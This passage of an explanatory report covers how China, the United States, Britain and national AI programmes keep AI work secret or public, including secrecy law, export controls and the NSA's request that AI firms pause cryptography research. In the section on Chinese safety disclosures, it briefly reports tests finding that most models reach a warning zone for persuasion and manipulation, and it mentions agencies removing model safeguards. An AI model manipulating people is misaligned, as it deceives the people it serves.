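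Some of the duties directly affect AI developers. Companies that do classified work, such as weapons research, must pass a government review and obtain a secrecy qualification. Organisations that handle state secrets must review information before they publish it. The government must also guard against individually harmless data revealing a secret when combined, which could happen when a developer assembles a large training set.

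When an agency is unsure whether something is secret, or two agencies disagree, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides. In suspected leak cases, the same offices determine whether the information was secret. They can also tell an agency to correct an improper classification. All these checks happen inside the executive, and journalists and outside researchers have no part in them.

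### Work secrets

Article 64 extends protection to "work secrets". These are matters that state bodies produce or obtain while carrying out their duties. They are not state secrets, but disclosing them would have some adverse effect. The law leaves the detailed rules to a separate measure. NBC Chicago reported that Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School called the article "the most problematic" part of the revision and warned that departments might apply the label too eagerly.

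China's revised State Secrets Law may have a modest effect on private business. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* concludes that the amendments mainly affect government agencies and companies with access to state secrets. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* doubts that legislators meant to increase the risks for companies.

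Daum's concern is more serious for what the public can learn about the government's own AI. Suppose a city's police force tests a model and finds that it often identifies the wrong suspect. Publishing the result might not threaten national security, but it would embarrass the force, and an official could call that embarrassment an adverse effect. American rules, by contrast, forbid officials to classify information to spare an agency embarrassment, although agencies can withhold unclassified documents in other ways.

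### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy a restricted model on computers overseas. They could still let foreigners use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

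The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers. This covers the models that Chinese companies have already released openly, which the government could not realistically recall. But the draft also offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might need a licence before publishing a new model that uses a listed technology. If the final rules work that way, officials will have a say in whether such models are released openly.

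Until a final list comes into force, companies must register in advance any exports of technologies on the draft list, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The list could also expose more people to exit bans. Since September, China has been able to stop people from leaving the country for breaching technology export rules, so each technology added to the controls creates another way an engineer could incur a ban. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology.

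### What Chinese developers publish about safety

Chinese laboratories are more open about safety than the travel controls might suggest. In September 2025 *Nature* published DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1, which included safety tests. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, roughly level with an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found that an external filter improved it. People who download the weights can run the model without the filter, in which case the moderate rating applies.

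In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a framework for managing severe AI risks with the consultancy Concordia AI. The laboratory also released test results for Chinese and American models on dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed the laboratory's red lines, but most reached its warning zone for persuasion and manipulation.

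Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour. China's cybersecurity standards committee has also published a national AI safety framework that lists loss of human control among the risks.

Foreign researchers can download the open models and repeat many of these tests, a check that American companies with closed weights do not offer. They cannot check how the Chinese government uses the models. A foreign laboratory can measure how often a published model helps with a cyberattack, but it cannot tell whether a Chinese intelligence agency has removed the model's safeguards or what the agency then did with it. Researchers can also estimate the size of Chinese data centres from satellite images and purchase records, though not what runs inside them.

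China may have internal controls despite the gap in the evidence. Tran cautions that missing evidence leaves an institution's capacity unresolved. Chinese ministries may test their systems carefully and correct mistakes, but the public has to take this on trust because the courts answer to the party, censors restrict the press and the national legislature does not act as a rival to the government.

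### How the demands compare with American ones

Both governments want advanced AI available for national security and try to keep it from rivals. They also object to certain political content in models.

| Aim | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Use by the state | Pentagon contracts must allow "any lawful use" | A legal duty to support intelligence work, and military-civil fusion |
| Control of supply | No supplier may be able to disable military AI; several vendors | American investment in leading developers needs clearance |
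| Political content | Agencies may not buy models with "ideological bias" | Every public chatbot must uphold "core socialist values" |
| Protecting technology | Vetting for classified work; voluntary security partnerships | Travel approval, exit bans and proposed export licences |

Many of China's demands apply to anyone who builds a leading model, while the American ones mostly apply to companies that want government business. A Chinese developer must meet the content rules before it can lawfully launch a chatbot for the public at home, but an American developer can sell the public a chatbot with any political slant and lose only its federal customers.

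Courts add to the difference between the US and China. Anthropic's lawsuits against the US government had mixed results, but they put officials' reasons on the public record. China's reported travel controls have produced no comparable record. The Next Web describes the passport rule as an exit ban "applied informally and without judicial review".

Reporters in the United States could read the judges' findings and quote named officials on both sides. In China, they had to rely on people who feared being identified, and the companies involved said nothing. As a result, readers know which two uses of AI Anthropic objected to, but not whether DeepSeek or Alibaba has ever raised an objection.

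China and the United States both restrict people who handle classified information. An American with a security clearance accepts scrutiny of foreign travel as a condition of the job. The Australian Institute of International Affairs points out that a private American AI researcher without a clearance is ordinarily free to resign and work elsewhere. This gives American staff some leverage, because a company or agency that treats them badly may lose them. Chinese researchers have less leverage once officials consider them important.

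The restrictions could also drive away some of the talent they are meant to keep. Bloomberg's report suggested that ambitious engineers may now leave earlier in their careers, before anyone puts them on a list. Damien Ma, director of Carnegie China, similarly said that for keeping talent "carrots are more important than sticks" (quoted in Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel for top AI talent*).

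## Do programmes built for national independence keep fewer secrets?

Some programmes built for national independence keep fewer secrets, but the wish for independence does not seem to be the reason. Switzerland publishes almost everything about its national model, and South Korea publishes much of how it picks and funds the companies that build its models. The United Arab Emirates also gives models away but reveals little about the institutions behind them. Britain and France pursue both independence and military AI. A government's openness about AI seems to depend more on how open its institutions already are and on whether its armed forces want the technology. Five programmes are too few to prove this, but they show that a state can pursue independence and still keep its AI work secret.

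| | Model weights public? | Training data public? | Spending and selection | Who evaluates | Defence use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland (Apertus) | Yes | Yes, through scripts that rebuild it | Public institutions build it, without a contest | Anyone can rerun the developers' tests | Not a stated aim |
| South Korea (national model project) | Yes, for the first models | Mostly not | Budgets, scoring weights and top scores are public | Outside experts, citizens and a private testing firm, under ministry rules | Stated focus is industry and public services |
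| France (Mistral) | For some models | No | A private company makes its own choices | Outsiders can test the open models | Yes |
| United Kingdom (Sovereign AI Unit and related schemes) | Planned for a national model | Unclear until release | Budgets and some contract values are public | A government institute | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates (Falcon) | Yes | A sample, for an early version | Mostly headline totals | No official independent body known | Unclear |

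### What Switzerland publishes

Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the Swiss national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They published the weights, the source code, the tests, copies of the model saved during training and scripts for reconstructing the training data (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus* technical report, 2025).

Apertus is unusual in publishing its data scripts, since most developers who publish weights reveal little about their training data beyond its size. Outsiders can use the scripts to check specific claims, such as the team's claim that it left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. The team also applied the opt-outs it found in January 2025 to older copies of the web.

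The technical report also includes a charter of values for the model, the standing instructions for its chatbot and the method the team used to train it on controversial topics. A Swiss citizen who suspects political bias in the model can look there for the cause.

Apertus is still in development. Version 1.5, which also handles images and audio, came out in July 2026, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Apertus 1.5*. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* that Apertus had more than four million downloads by September, but that weaknesses on key tasks still made it less competitive. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* website calls it competitive with the best open models of the same size.

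Switzerland's larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, or weights. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, 40 times as many. A foreign army would gain little from a model as small as Apertus, so Switzerland risks little by publishing its weights. We can't tell from Apertus whether the Swiss would be as open with a model that could break into well-defended networks.

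### How South Korea judges its models in public

South Korea has been open mainly about its funding and how it chose teams. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams to build national models after reviewing documents and presentations. It published its criteria, and the winners scored well for developing models in-house and for their open-source policies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*. When the teams presented their first models at a public event in Seoul, The Korea Times (2025) reported that the state had put in about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and staff.

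The ministry eliminates teams as the project goes on. In January 2026 it dropped two and later added a start-up, Motif Technologies. In August it dropped Motif, even though Motif's model ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a private firm's measure of AI performance. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that no model from outside the United States and China ranked higher.

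Outsiders can partly work out why. The ministry allotted 40 points to benchmarks (standard tests), 35 to expert assessments and 25 to users' opinions. The private index accounted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points. Motif scored 47 on it and LG AI Research 31, so Motif's lead on the index was worth only about four points out of 100. The ministry said Motif did less well on usability and practical application.

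At first the ministry would not say which team had led in each category. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the gaps were small and that publishing detailed scores could unfairly harm a company, according to a transcript of the briefing's questions and answers (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). Two days later the ministry published the top score and the average for each part of the evaluation. Upstage, one of the three surviving teams, had not come first in any part (서, 2026, *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*).

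The ministry also said the judges were ten outside experts, 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public. Officials had drawn the members of the public at random from about 1,400 applicants and checked them for conflicts of interest. Ryu said the public's scores did not change the result.

Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry said it would decide within 15 days, and in October the contest still had only the other three teams. The evaluation is least independent here because, although most of the judges came from outside, the ministry writes the rules, consults the remaining contestants about them and decides objections to its own rulings.

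The Korean government also changed its mind in public. In September, officials were reviewing whether to hold the final evaluation at all (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The project had aimed to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry now expects to name two finalists in February 2027 and to start a separate programme for more advanced models in March (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

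The government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in the new programme. Of this, 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 chips from the American company Nvidia, and the rest is for training data, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. More than four-fifths of the money for Korea's AI independence will therefore be spent on American chips, and anyone can read this in the published budget.

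### France and Britain combine independence with defence

Mistral, France's leading AI developer, lets anyone download some of its models but keeps its training data private. Chatham House found that France's official strategy stresses research that directly benefits society, such as better healthcare. But Mistral also does military work. It partnered with the German defence company Helsing in 2025, and in January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use its models on French infrastructure. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for defence or national security, so French officials can reveal much less about this work than Mistral reveals about its open models.

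Mistral has also argued that openness helps security. In July 2026 it joined Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies in a statement that said defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The companies warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. Several of them profit from open models, but they have a point that security is not always a reason for secrecy.

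In Britain, a group of companies is building a national model with open weights on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey white paper, gives its planned release as late 2026. The paper also reports that Britain's public AI computing capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS, a measure of calculating speed, within a year of the government's January 2025 action plan. The government publishes such totals, and it disclosed the price of its December contract with the defence company Arondite, but the Ministry of Defence can keep secret how the armed forces use Arondite's software.

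Britain's evaluator, the AI Security Institute, published an assessment of Kimi K3 with its American counterpart in July 2026, so it can be frank about a foreign model. Publishing a poor result for a British model would be a harder test of its independence, because the institute is now in the same department as the national AI strategy.

### Open models from closed institutions in the Gulf

Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre, has published the weights of its Falcon models since 2023. As with China's open models, researchers anywhere can test them, but the weights don't show how officials choose projects or use AI. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it has no free press or powerful elected legislature to check how the money was spent.

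Members of the US Congress and the Biden administration scrutinised G42, the leading Emirati AI company, over apparent ties to Emirati and Chinese surveillance and spyware firms. Researchers from Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, describe this scrutiny in Just Security's *Human Rights at Risk in the Sprint Toward AI Sovereignty*. They add that the Emirati government has long used surveillance tools and spyware against human rights defenders.

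Saudi Arabia's state-owned HUMAIN plans to invest more than $100 billion and build 2,200 megawatts of data centres. Chatham House says HUMAIN emphasises independence from both American and Chinese AI, while Woodward and Rogoyski count it as aligned with American technology rules. Both descriptions can be right, because HUMAIN develops its own Arabic models but runs them largely on American chips.

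### Dependence brings in another state's rules

A country that buys American chips also accepts American conditions. The UAE agreed to export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for a partnership with the United States that includes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and HUMAIN each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, provided they met American security and reporting requirements. The US government may therefore know more about Gulf data centres than local residents do.

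The terms can also change quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration divided the world into three tiers for access to AI chips, with 18 close allies at the top. The Trump administration cancelled the scheme in May, before its main rules took effect, and did not replace it.

Building AI at home often shifts a country's dependence on foreign suppliers rather than ending it. About 70% of the national AI projects tracked by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that builds its own data centre to avoid relying on an American cloud company may still need American chips to run it.

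American control over models became obvious in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models worldwide after the US government required licences for any foreign user. Companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, even if they used the models through another firm's cloud service. The more widely used of the two returned internationally on 1 July. The US government had published no criteria for the restriction. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

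### The Surrey white paper

Woodward and Rogoyski published their white paper in August 2026 in response to the withdrawal. They argue that governments increasingly need the best models to defend their networks, and that the United States has shown it can take those models away. Almost no other country can replace those models. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect single runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

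Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to give up on matching the frontier and buy more limited kinds of control. A state could run open or licensed models on its own computers for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than $10 million, and a national testing capacity would cost tens of millions a year. They also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access, including advance consultation and published criteria for any restriction.

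Their backup plan is to store the weights of open models, because a foreign government cannot switch off a copy it does not hold. But a copy is useful only to a country that can run it, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips working together for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 was also weaker than the best closed models in the British and American tests. It never achieved the most severe kind of break-in on 41 recent software flaws, whereas the most capable closed models averaged about 20.

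Even this backup could come under American influence. The United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models. If it asked allies to do the same, it would control both a country's main supply and its backup, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026).

Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they generalise from a single withdrawal, that their cost figures are rough, and that much of their evidence on AI-run cyberattacks comes from Anthropic's account of how attackers misused its model. The June 2026 withdrawal may also prove to be an exception, since access returned within weeks and American companies want foreign customers. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. This is plausible, because the withdrawal went ahead despite the commercial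 cost.

Woodward and Rogoyski's advice is about keeping access to AI, and a government could follow all of it without becoming more open. It could even become more secretive, since a government running a downloaded model has no supplier who could object. They also recommend independent testing and legal powers to audit AI systems, but citizens would benefit directly only if the auditors published their findings.

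### Censorship or accountability?

The Freedom House researchers fear that authoritarian governments will build censorship into national models. Their main example is Pathumma, a model meant to understand "Thai context and culture", which Thailand's National Science and Technology Development Agency introduced in early 2025. Thai authorities heavily censor criticism of the monarchy, and the researchers think developers who give in to official pressure will probably apply the same limits to their models.

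This is a prediction about Pathumma, and the researchers cite no test of its answers. Their evidence from China is stronger. In November 2025 Gazzetta, a media research lab, compared DeepSeek's chatbot with Gemini and ChatGPT on labour organising in China. DeepSeek's chatbot had more information on the subject but suppressed it more aggressively. A national model can therefore have more information about a country than its foreign rivals and still give citizens less of it.

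Governments can also use national AI to isolate people. A scientist working on Iran's national platform said its designers meant it to keep working if the country lost all connection to the global internet. That might make Iran more resilient during foreign sanctions, but it would also make it easier for the authorities to cut off the internet during protests.

The counterargument is that a foreign model can be politically slanted too, and its maker does not answer to local voters. A Thai citizen has little influence over a company in California or Hangzhou, but can in principle put pressure on the Thai government through elections, courts and newspapers. Civil society groups in Brazil have pressed for safeguards alongside a $4 billion national AI plan, and groups in India have made similar demands. Freedom House researchers accept that governments have legitimate reasons to build local AI,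 and they ask for human rights assessments and enough openness for democratic accountability.

This reply is convincing for countries where people can safely complain. In South Korea, a losing company challenged the ministry and newspapers reported its case. In Vietnam, where the authorities imprison people for criticising the government online, a domestic model may be harder to challenge than a foreign one, because the police can reach its developer as well as its users.

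Democracies also want models to reflect their views. GPT-4's description of the Dokdo islands as disputed encouraged South Korea to build its own models. Correcting a foreign model's mistakes about local history is reasonable, but officials could use the same argument to remove opinions they dislike. Publishing the model's values and training methods, as the Apertus team did, lets citizens judge whether officials have corrected mistakes or removed opinions. Open weights help even without those documents, because researchers abroad can ask the model sensitive questions without the government's permission.

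### Do some states gain from being ambiguous?

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that capable states between the United States and China can benefit from uncertainty. Tran calls them "technological swing states" and studies South Korea, Singapore and India. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, and the great powers cannot easily verify each other's claims. Trust therefore depends more on audits, certificates and published procedures, which a mid-sized country can provide. This uncertainty also gives such a country reason to delay choosing sides, because an early choice could tie it to the losing technology or the wrong ally.

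South Korea is Tran's example of delay. More than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, but it is also a close American ally. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2022 and 2023, South Korea obtained exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories. The exemptions gave the companies time to adjust without breaking with either country.

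Singapore relies more on published procedures. It introduced a model framework for AI governance in 2019 and has promoted audits and certification that companies from rival blocs can accept. Tran describes this openness about institutions as a substitute for disclosing how the models work. India has used its diplomatic position to influence what other countries discuss, for instance by steering the G20's 2023 AI talks towards development and inclusion.

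The advantage may not last. By mid-2025 the Trump administration was signalling that it might revoke South Korea's exemptions. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the Biden chip scheme as partial protection, but that scheme ended within months. Tran does not claim that the three governments planned their ambiguity, or that it directly caused their influence, so the argument is more useful as an account of their options than as proof that a strategy worked.

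Singapore's case suggests that a state can be open about its rules while staying vague about its alliances. But a government that wants to keep the United States and China unsure where it stands has a reason not to tell its own legislature what it has promised either of them in return for chips or models.

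## By what legal means do the United States and Britain keep AI work secret?

Both governments have strong powers to keep official AI work secret, whether their own staff or contractors do it, but much weaker powers over research that companies and universities fund themselves. No general American or British law lets officials classify an AI discovery simply because it is dangerous, and the US Constitution makes it hard for a court to block publication. Narrower laws cover nuclear data, patent applications and exports. Officials can also ask for restraint, as the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly did in late 2026 after AI companies found weaknesses in encryption.

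### Classification by executive order

President Obama issued Executive Order 13526 in 2009, and no later order appears to have replaced it. The order allows only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with delegated authority to decide that new information is secret. Many more people apply those decisions, because anyone who summarises classified material must carry its markings into the new document. An engineer can therefore make a report secret without judging whether secrecy is justified.

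The subjects that agencies may classify include cryptology and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems that relate to national security. These two cover much of what an agency would learn by testing a model's hacking skills. An agency may also classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. Secrecy normally lasts 10 years, and officials can extend it to 25, with exceptions for matters such as the design of weapons of mass destruction.

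Officials may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". They must also leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it, but nobody can enforce this rule in court. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment either, but this ban is hard for outsiders to use because they would first have to learn what officials had hidden.

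People with authorised access to classified information can challenge its classification before an impartial official or panel, then appeal to an interagency panel. Outsiders can ask an agency to review a particular document for release.

The order is not a criminal law, but employees who leak can lose their clearances and jobs, and prosecutors can charge them under the Espionage Act of 1917, which mainly protects defence information that the government has closely held. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, explains that a trial can expose more secrets. Agencies therefore often punish leaks administratively.

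### Freedom of information requests

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request a federal agency's records. Under Exemption 1, the agency may withhold information that is "in fact properly classified" under an executive order, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. The requester can sue, and a judge can inspect the documents privately. Congress guaranteed judges that power in 1974, a year after the Supreme Court ruled that a document containing classified information was exempt even if it also contained unclassified material. Judges usually defer to officials' predictions of harm from disclosure.

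An agency can classify a document after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes part in the decision. The Freedom of Information Act also exempts companies' confidential business information and anything that a separate statute keeps secret. One such statute, passed in 1959, lets the NSA withhold details of its activities whether or not it has classified them. The Act does not apply to private companies, so a journalist cannot use it to get test results that exist only on a developer's computers.

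### Contracts that require silence

Employees and contractors must sign a non-disclosure agreement, which normally binds them for life, before they see classified information. Some agencies also require staff to submit their later writing for review before publication. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the Vietnam War without submitting it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, although the government had not claimed that the book contained classified information. The executive order's challenge procedure does not cover documents under such review, so an author has to use the agency's own appeal process or go to court.

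Contracts impose secrecy on companies as well as individuals. A standard clause in defence contracts requires contractors to get approval before they release even unclassified information about their work, unless officials have agreed that the research is fundamental.

### American laws that reach private research

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers information about making or using nuclear weapons, producing material such as plutonium, and using such material to generate energy. This "restricted data" is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call it "born secret" because no official has to review it first. If a private company's model worked out a new bomb design, the government could argue that the design was secret as soon as the model produced it. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop its publication, and the publisher can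 contest the request. A finding about an AI model's hacking skills would not normally fall under the Act.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office shows sensitive patent applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. Inventors can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation, but they may not publish in the meantime.

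University researchers can receive such orders too. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed one on an encryption device designed by George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, then lifted it within months after protests. The Act depends on someone applying for a patent, so the Patent Office has nothing to examine when AI companies keep their training methods as trade secrets.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence to send listed technology abroad or to share it with a foreign citizen inside the United States. A laboratory may therefore need a licence to show a technique to its own foreign engineers. But the rules generally exempt published information, so a researcher may be able to post a method online without a licence but need one to email it privately to a colleague abroad. Universities have a similar exemption for fundamental research,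 which they lose if they accept limits on publishing the results.

The department can quickly change what it controls. The Biden administration's cancelled chip scheme would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, and a licence requirement led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Congress exempted such decisions from the usual court review of agency action, so companies have little chance to challenge them, although constitutional claims remain possible.

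### British secrecy law

The Official Secrets Act 1989 is still Britain's main law against leaks. Under the Act, whether a leak is a crime depends on who disclosed the information, what it was about and usually whether the disclosure caused damage or was likely to. It does not depend on whether officials marked the document Official, Secret or Top Secret.

Civil servants and government contractors commit an offence if they make a damaging disclosure about defence, intelligence or certain other subjects without permission. For present and former members of the intelligence services, any unauthorised disclosure about their intelligence work, even a harmless one, is a crime. A minister can extend this stricter rule to outsiders by written notice if their work is connected with the services. A researcher who helped GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, to test a model could receive such a notice.

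Journalists can also break the law by publishing a leak, but prosecutors must prove that publication caused damage and that the journalist knew, or had good reason to know, that damage was likely. The maximum sentence is two years, and most prosecutions need the Attorney General's consent. Defendants cannot argue that publication was in the public interest. In 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed this in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer. The judges reasoned that Shayler could have sought permission to speak and challenged a refusal in court.

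The National Security Act 2023 replaced the Official Secrets Acts of 1911 to 1939, which dealt with spying. One of its offences covers any information to which access is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be, to protect the United Kingdom's safety or interests. The government does not have to own the information, so a private laboratory's research could qualify. Prosecutors must show both a purpose prejudicial to the United Kingdom and a link to a foreign power, and the maximum sentence is life. A separate offence, with a maximum sentence of 14 years, covers passing trade secrets to a foreign power. Both offences help a company stop foreign spies from taking its secrets, but neither is aimed at a company that openly publishes its own work.

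Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 does not apply to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ. Other public bodies can refuse to release information that these agencies supplied or that relates to them. This exemption is absolute, so nobody has to weigh secrecy against the public interest. If GCHQ helped the AI Security Institute test a model, for example, the government could withhold GCHQ's contribution. A requester can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. They can argue that the information does not relate to the agencies, but not that the public needs it.

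As written, the American exemption for classified information is narrower than the British one, because it covers only material the agency has classified properly. The British exemption depends only on where the information came from or whom it concerns.

### Could a government classify private AI research?

The American order covers only government information, so it does not let an agency classify research that a company does on its own account. Security rules for contractors likewise let officials classify a discovery made outside government work only if it builds on classified information the contractor had already seen, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it.

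Congress could pass a wider law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher expect such a law to conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech, because it would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, even though they were a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take from that case the test that a restraint is allowed only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. They attribute this wording to the court as a whole, but it comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion.

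In 1979 the government did win an order stopping a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The federal judge reasoned that some information is so destructive that it threatens "the right of life itself". The government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter with similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. The case would in any event be a limited precedent for AI, because Congress had specifically authorised injunctions over nuclear data and everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do.

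In the 1990s, US courts considered whether software is speech. The government treated encryption programs as munitions and required a licence to export them, and it counted posting them online as export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who had written an encryption program called Snuffle, argued that the requirement stopped him from teaching and publishing his own work. A district court agreed in 1996 that his source code was speech, and a panel of appeal judges ruled two to one in his favour in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before a rehearing took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it.

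Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers read and discuss them, but probably does not protect model weights, because nobody exchanges ideas by reading trillions of numbers. If they are right, the government could more easily stop a company from releasing a model than from publishing a paper that explains how to build one. University research would have the strongest protection, and commercial research might have less.

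They also think a licensing system for new models would be easier to defend than classified research. It would need clear criteria, prompt decisions and court review, and the government would have to justify any refusal. Congress would have to create it, because courts are reluctant to find such broad powers in old laws. By contrast, the section on testing new models in President Trump's June 2026 order on AI security does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for publishing or releasing them.

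Mark and Scher support both classification and licensing, which makes their doubts about classification more convincing. They wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power in the way the government could for nuclear weapons. A working attack on the encryption that banks use would give the government a stronger case than a general fear of superintelligence, but the government would still have to prove that publishing that attack would cause immediate harm.

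British judges have been more willing to block publication. In the 1980s the government won temporary injunctions against newspapers that reported on *Spycatcher*, the memoir of Peter Wright, another former MI5 officer. The European Court of Human Rights later accepted the early injunctions but ruled that keeping them in place after the book went on sale in the United States violated free expression. The government based its argument on Wright's duty of confidence to the Crown. A private researcher who never worked for the state or received its secrets would not normally owe this duty.

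### One finding in four settings

If someone discovers that an AI model can break into a network whose operators have closed the known ways in, their right to publish the discovery depends mostly on whom they were working for.

| Who makes the finding | Who may publish it in the United States | Who may publish it in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A government agency | The agency, if it decides not to classify the finding | The department or intelligence service responsible |
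| A contractor working for that agency | The contractor, with the agency's approval | The contractor, with official approval |
| A company testing its own model | The company | The company |
| A university using its own money | The researchers | The researchers |

An official at an American agency could classify the finding as a capability related to national security. An employee who disagreed could challenge the decision internally but could not publish in the meantime. In Britain, a GCHQ employee who revealed the finding would commit an offence even if the disclosure harmed nobody.

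In the United States, a contractor or a holder of a government grant or licence who believes that a new finding should be secret must protect it and send it to the agency, which has 30 days to decide. A British contractor's employees could be prosecuted under the 1989 Act if they disclosed the finding without permission and caused damage.

The company does not need either government's approval to announce its result, provided it used no official secrets and has not agreed to keep the result confidential. Its engineers may have less freedom, because their employment contracts usually forbid them to reveal confidential work. Export rules may also apply if the company privately sends the attack method to a customer abroad. If the company reports the finding to an agency, the agency can classify its own analysis, but this does not normally make the company's original report secret.

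The university's freedom to publish depends partly on who funds the work. A defence grant may require approval before publication, although a 1985 presidential directive favours leaving the results of federally funded fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classifies them. The ban on classifying basic research might not prevent that, since breaking into protected networks is clearly related to national security. If the university uses its own money, with no such conditions on publication, it is in much the same position as the company.

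If the company published a fact first, the agency's staff might still have to keep their own version of it secret, because the publication would not automatically declassify that version.

### Secrecy by request

The NSA protects the US government's communications and breaks foreign codes. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The Trump administration asked them to pause this work. One worry among intelligence officials was that China might steal it.

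The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause cryptography research. The agency also wanted any further research limited to a small team that would coordinate with it, according to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and none mentions a classification order, court order or statute that required the companies to agree.

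On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

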